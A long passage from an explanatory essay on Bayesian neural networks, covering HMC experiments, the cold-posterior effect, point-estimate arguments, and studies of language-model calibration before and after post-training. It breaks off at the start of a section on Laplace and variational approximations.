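On clean images, HMC was six percentage points more accurate than the single SGD network and one point more accurate than the ensemble. It also had the best log-likelihood. The single network was very overconfident and had the worst calibration error, while HMC and the ensemble were about equally well calibrated. HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on IMDB, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative.

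Individual HMC samples made confident predictions, even where those predictions conflicted. On some test images, one sample gave the correct class a probability near 1 and another gave it a probability near 0. The average was well calibrated because the samples' predictions differed where the data allowed more than one answer. HMC beat SGD at every prior width Izmailov and colleagues tried, and they think these differences between samples may explain why the width mattered so little.

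These gains are real, but a better network can improve accuracy more. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) reports 95.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a single set of weights in a much larger network after 250 passes. The comparison is loose, since that network also had more training images, but it shows that little of the achievable accuracy depended on exact inference.

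The results on corrupted images were surprising, because robustness to unfamiliar inputs was one of the main reasons for wanting Bayesian networks. Averaged over all corruptions, HMC only matched the single SGD network. At high intensities it did worse, and the ensemble was consistently more robust. Minibatch samplers, which need less compute but follow the posterior less closely, also beat HMC on these images.

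Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the problem on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With strong random noise added to the test images, the SGD network classified about 60 percent of them correctly, but a single HMC sample classified only about 20 percent correctly. Their explanation is that each HMC sample fits the training data less well than the SGD solution, and that averaging the samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones.

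The prior probably explains much of this. In pictures of handwritten digits, a pixel in the corner is always black, so its value is zero and the weights attached to it never affect the output. The data therefore carry no information about those weights, and their exact posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks them towards zero. If noise then lights up the corner pixel, it barely affects the SGD network's output, whereas each HMC sample multiplies the pixel's value by random weights. The problem probably extends beyond corner pixels, because on CIFAR-10 most weights had nearly the same spread under the posterior as under the prior.

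The posterior is correct given the prior, but the prior describes digit images poorly. Under a prior that treats corner pixels like any others, a learner who has never seen one lit should be unsure what it means, but in digit images those pixels don't matter. A point estimate can do better here because it discards the part of the posterior that came from the prior alone.

### Did the chains reach the posterior?

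HMC is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Izmailov and colleagues concede that regions their chains never reached could, in theory, hold most of the posterior probability. The usual check, a statistic called R-hat, compares the variance of the samples pooled across chains with the average variance within a chain. It is close to 1 if all the chains cover the same regions.

The check went fairly well for predictions, with R-hat below 1.1 for about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on IMDB. R-hat was also small for most of the weights but very large for some, which means the chains were sampling from different parts of weight space.

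How much this matters is debatable. Chains stuck in copies of the same solution that differ only in the order of their hidden units would fail the check on weights but make the same predictions. In the forum comment *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that the failure is serious. Simple functions occupy far more of weight space than complicated ones, so a sampler has to spend the right share of its time in each region. Agreement between predictions cannot show that it does. Bushnaq suspects that the chains jump rapidly between regions and so spend too much time in small ones that generalise badly.

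The general point is sound, but the suggested mechanism is doubtful. If a chain moves freely between regions, the accept-or-reject step makes it visit them in the right proportions in the long run, so the danger is that it cannot move between them. Bushnaq also describes HMC as generalising worse than SGD, but this is true only for the corrupted images.

Sharma and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the chains fell short. They compared the three chains using the samples the original team had released. All three agreed on 90 percent of the clean test images but on fewer than 60 percent for some corruptions. To test whether the small number of samples caused this, they built artificial chains by resampling the first one. These agreed on more than 94 percent of images on both clean and corrupted sets, so the real chains differed far more than chance would explain. On some heavily corrupted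 sets, the real chains' accuracies were up to eight percentage points apart, and the second chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption.

So the label "near-exact" fits the clean images reasonably well, but the corrupted images much less well. This weakens the case that exact Bayesian inference is fragile, since a complete sample of the posterior might average over a wider range of functions. It doesn't remove the case, because HMC accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over all corruptions, varied by about one point between chains, while the gap to the ensemble was six points.

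Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern on small regression problems, where HMC is much easier to run. They sampled only the largest weights of a trained network, held the rest fixed, and then increased the number they sampled. As they did so, predictions on ordinary test data improved and then levelled off. On inputs from a range missing from the training data, predictions improved at first and then got worse.

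### The dispute over cold posteriors

A year before the HMC experiment, Florian Wenzel and colleagues had cast doubt on the exact posterior in another way. They worked with what is known as a tempered posterior:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [ p(D | w) × p(w) ]^(1/T)

This is the ordinary posterior at temperature T = 1. A "cold" posterior has T below 1 and is more concentrated around its peaks, and as T approaches 0 only the MAP estimate is left. For the coin after three heads, setting T = 1/2 is equivalent to counting every toss twice, which raises the forecast from 0.8 to 0.875.

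If the prior and likelihood are right and inference is exact, cooling the posterior should not improve predictions on average. But Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that it helped a lot. Their Bayesian networks predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD at T = 1 and needed cooling to do well. If this had been a general property of exact posteriors, exact updating with the standard priors would not have been worth doing even if it took no extra compute.

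Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation. They ran Wenzel's code on CIFAR-10 with and without it, and with two kinds of normalisation:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% |

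Cooling the posterior added about four points with augmentation and subtracted two to three without it. In HMC runs on the film reviews at six temperatures between 0.03 and 10, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated.

Augmentation has this effect because it changes how much the data should count. Several shifted and mirrored versions of a photograph carry more information than one, but the usual formula still counts the photograph once. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes this as undercounting, which leaves the likelihood too soft and the network underfitted. Cooling sharpens the likelihood, and *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) shows that doing so without changing the prior is enough to correct the error.

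That could not be the full explanation, though. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues built models in which augmentation has a valid likelihood, and cooling still helped. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that each of those three factors can produce the effect by itself.

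Curation means discarding ambiguous examples when assembling a dataset. Suppose curators keep a photograph only if three annotators independently give it the same label. If each annotator would choose that label with probability p, all three do so with probability p³. A model that uses p treats the label as much noisier than it is, and cooling partly corrects for that. Arbel and colleagues note that priors with heavier tails than the Gaussian reduce the effect, and that a likelihood with a better model of label noise removes only part of it.

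Even with HMC, networks sometimes predict better when the likelihood is given extra weight. In their small regression problems, Sharma and colleagues multiplied the log-likelihood by a factor chosen to give the best predictions on held-out data. The best factor was 1 for one dataset but 6 and 8 for the other two, which is equivalent to counting each observation six or eight times. Data augmentation can't explain this, because none was used. The most likely causes are the prior and the assumed noise.

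More recent work attributes much of the cold-posterior effect to approximation. Duffield and colleagues returned to the film reviews with a network of 2.7 million weights. They found a strong effect when they approximated the posterior by a Gaussian, but only a very mild one when they sampled from it.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in linear regression, the mean-field approximation can cause the effect even when the prior and likelihood are both correct. This approximation fits a separate Gaussian to each weight and ignores how the weights vary together.

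A case with two weights shows how this happens. Each weight has a prior variance of 1, the noise variance is 1, and there are ten observations, all at the input (1, 1). The data determine the sum of the weights well but give no information about their difference. At the input (1, 1), the exact posterior gives the prediction a variance of 2/21, or 0.095. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/11, so the prediction has a variance of 2/11, or 0.18, nearly twice the exact value. Cooling the approximation to T = 11/21 gives the exact variance at this input. At the input (1, −1), which is unlike anything in the data, the approximation still gives 0.18, but the exact variance is 2, so cooling increases the error by lowering the approximate variance further.

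The error can be much larger with more weights. For a hundred weights and ten observations at an input of all ones, the exact variance is about 0.1 and the mean-field variance is about 9.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that a cold-posterior effect implies both a misspecified model and underfitting. This is reasonable when inference is exact, but the regression example shows that it fails for approximate posteriors, which are the only kind most people compute.

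Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, directly compared possible causes of the cold posterior effect. They trained networks on three image datasets without augmentation, using seven approximate methods, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The prior family made almost no difference to the effect, but the method mattered a lot. The effect was pronounced for mean-field methods and weak for methods that train several networks and push them apart. They kept the settings of each prior fixed and tried only simple families, so this doesn't show that priors are unimportant.

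Wenzel's result therefore held for Bayesian neural networks as people built them, but it was weak evidence against exact updating. If cooling the posterior helps, something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the approximation, and we can't tell which from the improvement alone.

### Faster samplers in 2025 and 2026

Two recent methods make sampling faster by giving up part of HMC's guarantee. In 2025, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues introduced a method that starts each chain from a trained network, so it doesn't have to search for a region of high probability. It also drops the accept-or-reject step and relies on a carefully tuned step size to keep the resulting error small. It was up to ten times faster than a widely used self-tuning version of HMC, with predictions at least as good. A standard run takes 60,000 steps per chain with two gradients each, or 120,000 passes over the data,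 compared with 20 million for one of the CIFAR-10 chains. The method still needs the full dataset for every gradient.

*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) calls running the sampler on the full data impractical for large datasets and adapts it to minibatches. The paper proves that the sampler still targets the right distribution if the minibatch noise is equally strong in every direction, but generally settles into a wrong one if the noise is uneven, as it usually is in practice. On a ten-dimensional test problem with a known answer, a measure of bias was 0.0001 for the full-data sampler and 0.5 for the simplest minibatch version under correlated noise. Rescaling the gradients to even out the noise reduced the bias to 0.055, still several hundred times the full-data figure.

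## What a point estimate discards, and when that does no harm

Samplers use nearly all of their computation to measure the posterior's spread. Ordinary training skips this and keeps one setting of the weights, ŵ. Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, treats that choice as a crude approximation to the posterior that puts all of the probability on ŵ. Replacing the posterior with this approximation reduces the integral in the Bayesian model average to p(y | x, ŵ), the prediction of an ordinary network.

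### What goes missing

Even a well-chosen ŵ does not show how much predictions vary across plausible weights. After the coin lands heads three times, the posterior mean of 0.8 is the exact probability of heads on the next toss. But treating 0.8 as fixed gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for two more heads, while the exact answer is 2/3. This is too low because, with so little evidence so far, another head should raise the forecast for the following toss.

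A point estimate also discards the alternative solutions. Wilson cites experiments that found large valleys in weight space where the training loss stays low but the networks make meaningfully different predictions on test data. A developer who keeps only one network from such a valley can't tell which inputs the others would have answered differently.

The point estimate ŵ also does not show which weights the data determined. Suppose the data fixed the sum of two weights but not their difference, and a new observation then shows that the first weight is too low. An exact update raises the first weight and lowers the second, so the sum stays about right. A gradient step on the new observation alone raises the first weight but leaves the second unchanged. This makes the sum wrong, which is a very small example of forgetting.

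Wilson argues that the harm done by using a point estimate depends on how sharply peaked the posterior is. For neural networks, which the data leave underdetermined, he argues that many imperfect alternatives would be better than a single point, including poor Gaussian fits. But a poor Gaussian fit can be worse than a point estimate. In the earlier regression example with a hundred weights, the point estimate's variance of zero is much closer to the exact variance of 0.1 than the mean-field Gaussian's 9.

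### The mean and the peak

The posterior mean worked for the next toss of the coin, but it is usually a bad choice for a network. Averaging just two swapped copies was enough to ruin the absolute-value network, and the mean of the whole posterior fails in the same way. Take a network with one layer of K hidden units and a prior that treats the units alike. Swapping two units leaves the posterior unchanged, so every unit must have the same mean incoming weights, ū, and the same mean outgoing weight, v̄. A network built from these means computes

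K × v̄ × φ(ū · x)

where φ is the activation function. However large K is, this is a single hidden unit with its output scaled up. With tanh units it is worse still, because reversing the signs of a unit's weights also leaves the posterior unchanged. Both means are then zero, and the network gives the same output for every input.

Gradient descent avoids the problem by settling near one peak of one copy. But the position of a posterior peak depends on how we write the parameter. After three heads, the posterior density over θ is 4θ³, which peaks at θ = 1. If we use the log-odds, log(θ/(1−θ)), instead, the density is proportional to θ⁴(1−θ), which peaks at θ = 0.8. The learner's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the MAP estimate changes from 1, which treats heads as certain, to 0.8, which matches the exact forecast. As Wilson notes, the model average doesn't depend on this choice.

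### Posteriors that narrow as data grow

The classical defence of point estimates is that, with enough data, the posterior becomes so narrow that a point describes it well. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this precise. Under its conditions, the posterior after N independent observations is approximately

Normal( ŵ, I(w\*)⁻¹ / N )

Here ŵ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, w\* is the true weights, and I is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how quickly the expected fit worsens as the weights move away from w\*. The posterior's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the prior's influence vanishes as N grows.

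For the coin, I = 1/(θ(1−θ)). After 399 heads and 99 tails, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.018, which agrees with the exact posterior. After three heads, putting the estimate of 1.0 into the formula gives a standard deviation of zero, while the exact figure is 0.16. So the theorem helps only when N is large, and it provides no threshold for how large N must be.

The usual conditions are that some w\* describes the data, that it doesn't lie on the edge of the permitted range, that no other setting makes the same predictions, that the Fisher information has an inverse, and that the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different settings always make different predictions. Neural networks are not identifiable, because of the swapped copies. The Fisher information also has no inverse, because it is zero in the directions where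 the likelihood is flat. Nor does the number of weights tend to stay fixed, since developers tend to build larger networks when they have more data. The 16-billion-weight Instella-MoE model had about 440 training tokens per weight on average, but the tokens still carried no information about some directions.

A point estimate does no harm when all the weight settings still plausible given the data compute the same function. It can do harm when those settings agree on the training inputs but differ elsewhere. In the earlier regression example with two weights, every observation was at the input (1, 1). After N observations, the variance of the prediction at that input is 2/(1 + 2N), which is about 0.000001 after a million, so a point estimate is safe there. At the input (1, −1), the variance stays at 2 however many observations arrive, so a point estimate's prediction there is still a guess.

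Narrowing can also be harmful when the model is wrong. Wilson points out that the model average assumes exactly one hypothesis is correct, and that with more data it converges on the maximum-likelihood solution even if a mixture would predict better. For instance, a learner who allows only θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 will usually be almost certain of one of them after watching many tosses of a fair coin, although an equal mix of the two would give the correct probability of heads, 0.5.

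Approximating the posterior at each step adds a further difficulty, because early errors carry into every later update. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) extends the result to a sequence of approximate updates, but conjectures that it fails when each update uses a single data point. *Bayesian online learning in the one-pass regime* (2026) proves a version that doesn't need ever-larger minibatches. Its method begins with a warm-start phase that brings the estimate close to the true parameter, because the quadratic approximation used in the updates is valid only there.

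### The one-epoch argument

A newer defence doesn't need identifiable weights. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, considers training for a single epoch, so that the network meets each example once. Overfitting here means the excess confidence that networks tend to develop over many epochs. The argument goes as follows:

1. Ordinary training on a finite dataset rewards false certainty. The lowest possible training loss belongs to a network that gives probability 1 to every answer that happened to occur.
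2. What a developer wants is a low loss on new data from the same source, known as the test loss. Nobody can calculate it without knowing the process that generates the data, but a Bayesian learner can average it over the posterior.
3. The forecast that minimises this averaged loss is the Bayesian model average. For the coin, the same calculation singled out 0.8.
4. In a single epoch, every minibatch is a fresh draw from the source, and the current weights don't depend on it. Averaged over the minibatches that might have come up, the gradient g therefore equals the gradient of the true test loss L: E[ g(t) | w(t) ] = ∇L(w(t)).
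5. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent will then find a local minimum of the test loss, which is the quantity that Bayesian inference also tries to minimise.

Aitchison concludes that there is no good reason to expect Bayesian pretraining to reduce overfitting or improve calibration, and that it probably isn't worth the extra compute. The argument doesn't extend to a second epoch, because by then the weights already depend on every example, so the gradients no longer match the gradient of the true test loss on average.

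Experiments had already shown part of this. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) compared ten passes over 45 million tokens with one pass over 450 million, at a time when developers commonly trained language models for dozens of epochs. The ten-pass run reached its best loss after 65,000 steps, and the single-pass run matched it after 20,000. The single-pass run showed no overfitting, and dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, only slowed it down. Komatsuzaki's explanation was that fresh training samples are practically the same as samples from the test distribution.

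### Three heads in a single pass

The argument is weak where it infers a minimised test loss from unbiased gradients. Such gradients eventually bring the weights to a minimum, but a real training run stops when the data run out, which may be sooner. The model average, by contrast, is the best forecast given the available data, however few they are.

The coin shows the difference. A running average uses each toss once:

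q(t) = q(t−1) + ( y(t) − q(t−1) ) / t

where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This is gradient descent on half the squared error with a learning rate of 1/t. Every toss is fresh and every gradient is unbiased. After three heads, q is 1.0, the same absurd forecast that maximum likelihood gives.

Aitchison's argument uses the logarithmic loss, so we can also try gradient steps on the coin's log-odds, starting from even odds. After three heads, the forecast is 0.54 with a learning rate of 0.1, 0.76 with a rate of 1, and 0.99 with a rate of 10. The 0.76 is close to the exact 0.8 only because a rate of 1 happens to suit three tosses.

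The gap shrinks with more tosses. After 399 heads and 99 tails, the running average gives 0.801 and the exact forecast is 0.800. If every toss is heads, the difference is 1/(N+2) after N tosses, or about one in a million after a million. This is consistent with Aitchison, who describes the setting as data-rich, but it shows that the close match comes from having plenty of data rather than from the single pass. The single pass alone guarantees only that the loss on each new minibatch, measured before the update, is a fair estimate of the current test loss, so a developer can track the model's performance without a separate test set.

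Aitchison presented the argument in November 2024 at a week-long seminar of Bayesian researchers. Fortuin, Khan and colleagues report in *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI* that the discussion turned to this kind of running score and to the role of priors when data are limited. These are the right points on which to test the argument, because large training runs are short of data in several ways that aren't apparent from the total number of tokens.

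### Text seen more than once

Single-epoch training depends on a supply of new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year while the computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold. The paper examines what a developer should do with unlimited computation and only 200 million tokens.

Repeating the tokens helped a network of 300 million weights at first, but after too many epochs its loss on held-out text began to rise. Making the network bigger didn't solve the problem, since one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Raising weight decay to as much as about 30 times the usual amount, which in MAP terms means using a much narrower prior, did solve it. Larger networks then kept improving, towards a projected loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large one.

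Averaging several separately trained networks did better. For networks of 300 million weights, the projected limit of the loss was 3.34, and an average of only three beat 3.43. Tuning the networks for use in an average lowered the limit to 3.27. Lowering the loss from 3.43 to 3.34 raises the probability of the typical correct token by about 9 percent.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a similar pattern on 10 to 100 million tokens. The loss on held-out text was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, then rose while the training loss kept falling. Larger networks reached their lowest held-out loss in fewer epochs. With the same amount of computation, an average of four networks had a loss 0.16 lower than one network of twice the width.

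Their theory, which they derive for a simpler kind of model and for squared error, explains where the gain comes from. The test loss of an average of E networks is

C_cross + ( C_self − C_cross ) / E

where C_self is the expected squared error of one network and C_cross is the expected product of two networks' errors on the same input. If C_self is 1.0 and C_cross is 0.6, one network has a loss of 1.0, four have 0.7, and no number of networks gets below 0.6. Averaging removes the errors that differ between networks. It can't remove the ones they share because they all learned from the same data.

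So a single network loses accuracy when text repeats, as Aitchison's argument allows. It is unclear how much of that loss an exact posterior would recover, because both experiments average the logarithms of the networks' probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, and neither weights the networks by posterior probability. The effect of stronger weight decay also shows that part of the loss came from a badly chosen point estimate.

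### Rare facts, unfamiliar inputs and small datasets

A training run can have plenty of data overall but very little about a particular fact. If someone's birthday appears in three documents, the network has three observations of it, even if the training set contains trillions of tokens. Such facts make up so little of the text that errors on them hardly affect the average test loss, which is what the one-epoch argument is about.

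Networks can partly compensate by pooling similar facts. A network trained on thousands of obscure birthdays can learn how often its guesses about them are right and assign probabilities to match. There is some evidence that this happens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that pretrained models were generally well calibrated even on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong. But calibration is measured over a whole set of questions, so a well-calibrated model can still be confidently wrong about individual facts.

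Unfamiliar inputs are a harder case, because the test loss in the argument covers only inputs from the same source as the training data. In the regression example, a million fresh observations still left the answer at (1, −1) undetermined. Sommer and Rügamer's 2026 paper *Position*, which argues that sampling is the future of Bayesian deep learning, cites an experiment in which Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3. The extra information in the posterior helped to detect unfamiliar inputs. The chance that an unfamiliar input got a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one was 0.80 with ordinary training and 0.95 with a minibatch version of HMC. But sampling didn't improve the predictions, and its loss on English text was slightly worse, at 4.40 against 4.20.

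Fine-tuning on a small dataset breaks both conditions, since there are few examples and training usually repeats them. Aitchison exempts training that needs several epochs, and suggested at the seminar that Bayesian methods are easier to apply after pretraining, for example to LoRA adapters. Defenders of Bayes's theorem also pointed to fine-tuning on small datasets when the seminar debated whether the theorem is "broken" for large models, so the two sides seem to agree about this case.

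### Calibration before and after post-training

If the one-epoch argument is right, pretraining should produce well-calibrated models without any posterior. The argument doesn't cover post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, because those stages often reward something other than the probability of the correct answer. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training.

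Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense measured it in six newer models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). They tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters. The post-trained versions answered in their normal chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | ECE, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, post-trained |
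|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 0.066 | 69.1% | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 0.057 | 79.3% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 0.043 | 73.0% | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 0.040 | 83.2% | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 0.062 | 58.1% | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 0.103 | 74.5% | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. The ECE rose by 0.158 on average, with 0.131 from post-training and the rest from the chat format. The pretrained models' good calibration scores also depend on how one measures confidence. When the researchers asked the pretrained Gemma 3 (27B) to state a percentage for each option, its ECE was 0.52.

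Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on open-ended questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion weights. When the same models reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples disagreed with it.

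The explanation from Nakkiran and colleagues supports part of Aitchison's case. If a model is right 60 percent of the time when its confidence is 70 percent, lowering that confidence to 60 percent would reduce its test loss by about 0.02 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its test loss. They assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. The adjustment is hard to learn for a model that reasons before answering, because the model often can't predict what it will conclude.

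The same reasoning explains why the image networks in the HMC experiments were overconfident. Language model developers monitor test loss and stop training before it rises, whereas people who train image classifiers often monitor accuracy and keep training after the test loss has started to rise.

Post-training does not always harm calibration. In one family of models built on Mistral-7B, Nakkiran and colleagues found that training on worked examples, which still uses the logarithmic loss, mostly preserved calibration, while training on preferences between pairs of answers did not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

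A posterior over the weights wouldn't fix incentives like these. Some of the miscalibration can be reduced without changing the weights. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own or as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Presenting it as the user's lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how they asked.

Users of commercial models usually see only post-trained versions, whose stated confidence varies a lot in quality. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro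 both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five models did worse than random guessing. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it does not measure calibration alone.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an expected calibration error on proof tasks of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest of the models tested. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 percent confidence and was right about 82 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when irrelevant material buried it.

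The largest gap comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that were valid and still open, its average forecast was 62 percent, but it settled nine, or 10 percent. Selecting problems with high forecasts favors those that a noisy forecaster has overestimated, but a calibrated forecaster would still have settled about as many as it predicted. The forecasts did help to rank the problems, since the model settled 4 of the 17 that it had rated at 75 percent or more and 5 of the other 70.

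## Gaussian approximations: Laplace, variational training and Bayesian adapters

Putting a Gaussian around a point estimate is the simplest way to recover some of the uncertainty it discards. The Gaussian is centred on one setting of the weights, and its spread shows how far the weights could move before the fit became much worse. The Laplace approximation computes the spread after ordinary training, while variational inference learns it during training. For a large network, the full covariance matrix is too big to store, so the quality of both methods depends on which parts of it they leave out.

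### The Laplace approximation

Write L(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w). The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)), and its peak ŵ is the setting that minimises L. Near the peak, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ∇L(ŵ)ᵀ(w − ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L at ŵ. The slope ∇L(ŵ) is zero at a minimum, so the middle term vanishes and

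p(w | D) ≈ constant × exp( −½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ) )

This is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The more sharply L curves in a direction, the smaller the variance in that direction. A Gaussian's normalising constant has a known formula, so there is no need to compute the evidence integral.

For the coin after three heads, the method fails on θ because the posterior peaks at the edge, θ = 1, where the slope isn't zero, but it works on the log-odds, the form in which a neural network usually produces a probability. In log-odds, L = −4 log θ − log(1−θ), the peak is at θ = 0.8, or log-odds of 1.39, and the second derivative there is 5θ(1−θ) = 0.8. The approximation is therefore a Gaussian with mean 1.39 and variance 1/0.8 = 1.25. Averaging θ over it gives a forecast of about 0.75 for another head, compared with the exact forecast of 0.8. The exact posterior for the log-odds has mean 1.83,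 variance 1.93 and a long tail on the high side, which the approximation misses because it uses only the location and curvature of the peak.

David MacKay first applied the Laplace approximation to neural networks in 1992. Antorán Cabiscol's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), explains two changes that make the approximation usable. One replaces the Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the second derivatives of the network itself. In McDonald and Barron's analysis, those derivatives produce the term that can bend the log-posterior either way. Without them the curvature is never negative, so the variances are never negative either.

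The other change replaces the network, for prediction only, with its linear approximation around ŵ:

f(w, x) ≈ f(ŵ, x) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

where f is the network's output and J(x) contains its derivatives with respect to the weights. The output for an input x then has a Gaussian distribution with mean f(ŵ, x) and covariance J(x) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ. The mean is the original network's output, so for a regression problem the method adds error bars and leaves the prediction alone.

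Neil Lawrence found in 2000 that sampling weights from the Gaussian and running the real network with them gave very poor predictions, which did not fit even the training data. Antorán Cabiscol reproduces the failure on a small problem. The region of good weights is curved, so a Gaussian around the peak also covers settings where the real network fits badly. The linear approximation still behaves well at those settings.

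### Cheaper versions of the curvature matrix

The diagonal version keeps only each weight's own curvature. In the earlier regression example, with two weights and ten observations at the input (1, 1), the curvature matrix has 11 on the diagonal and 10 elsewhere. Dropping the 10s gives each weight a variance of 1/11, or 0.09. The correct variance is 11/21, or 0.52, because one weight can change a lot if the other changes in the opposite direction.

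A Kronecker-factored version approximately preserves the dependence between weights in the same layer. For one training example, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors: the layer's input and the error signal at its output. The method averages the products of input entries in one small matrix and the products of error entries in another, then approximates each entry of the curvature matrix by multiplying an entry of the first by an entry of the second. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full curvature matrix has 2.8 × 10^14 entries. The two small matrices have 33.6 million entries in total and are enough to compute the approximation's inverse. The method assumes that inputs and error signals vary independently, and it ignores covariance between layers.

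A last-layer version puts a distribution on the final layer only and treats the earlier layers as fixed. The output is linear in the final layer's weights, so the linear approximation introduces no error. But the method ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers map an unfamiliar photograph to the same features as a familiar one, the two get the same uncertainty. The last layer of a language model is also large. With 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it has 524 million weights.

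Shen, Daheim and colleagues tested a last-layer Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10 in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024). It lowered the ECE of a ResNet-20 from 0.040 to 0.033 and changed little else.

Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) directly compared the diagonal and Kronecker-factored versions in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, training only a small number of added weights. The table shows averages over the six sets.

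| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 76.4% | 0.199 | 0.69 |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |

The diagonal version greatly lowered the loss but slightly worsened the ECE. On one dataset, ARC-Easy, its accuracy was 80.5 percent and its ECE was 0.345. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.195 of that, because a model that is right 80.5 percent of the time can't overstate its accuracy by more than 19.5 percentage points on average. The rest must come from underconfidence. This fits Odgers and colleagues' finding that ignoring covariance can lead to overestimating the uncertainty of predictions on familiar inputs.

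For medium-sized networks, it is possible to keep all the covariances between weights without computing the full covariance matrix explicitly. In a thesis, Antorán Cabiscol turns sampling from the linearised network's posterior into an optimisation problem that SGD can solve, and applies this method to a ResNet-50, an image network with 25 million weights, without assuming that any of them are independent.

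### The variational objective

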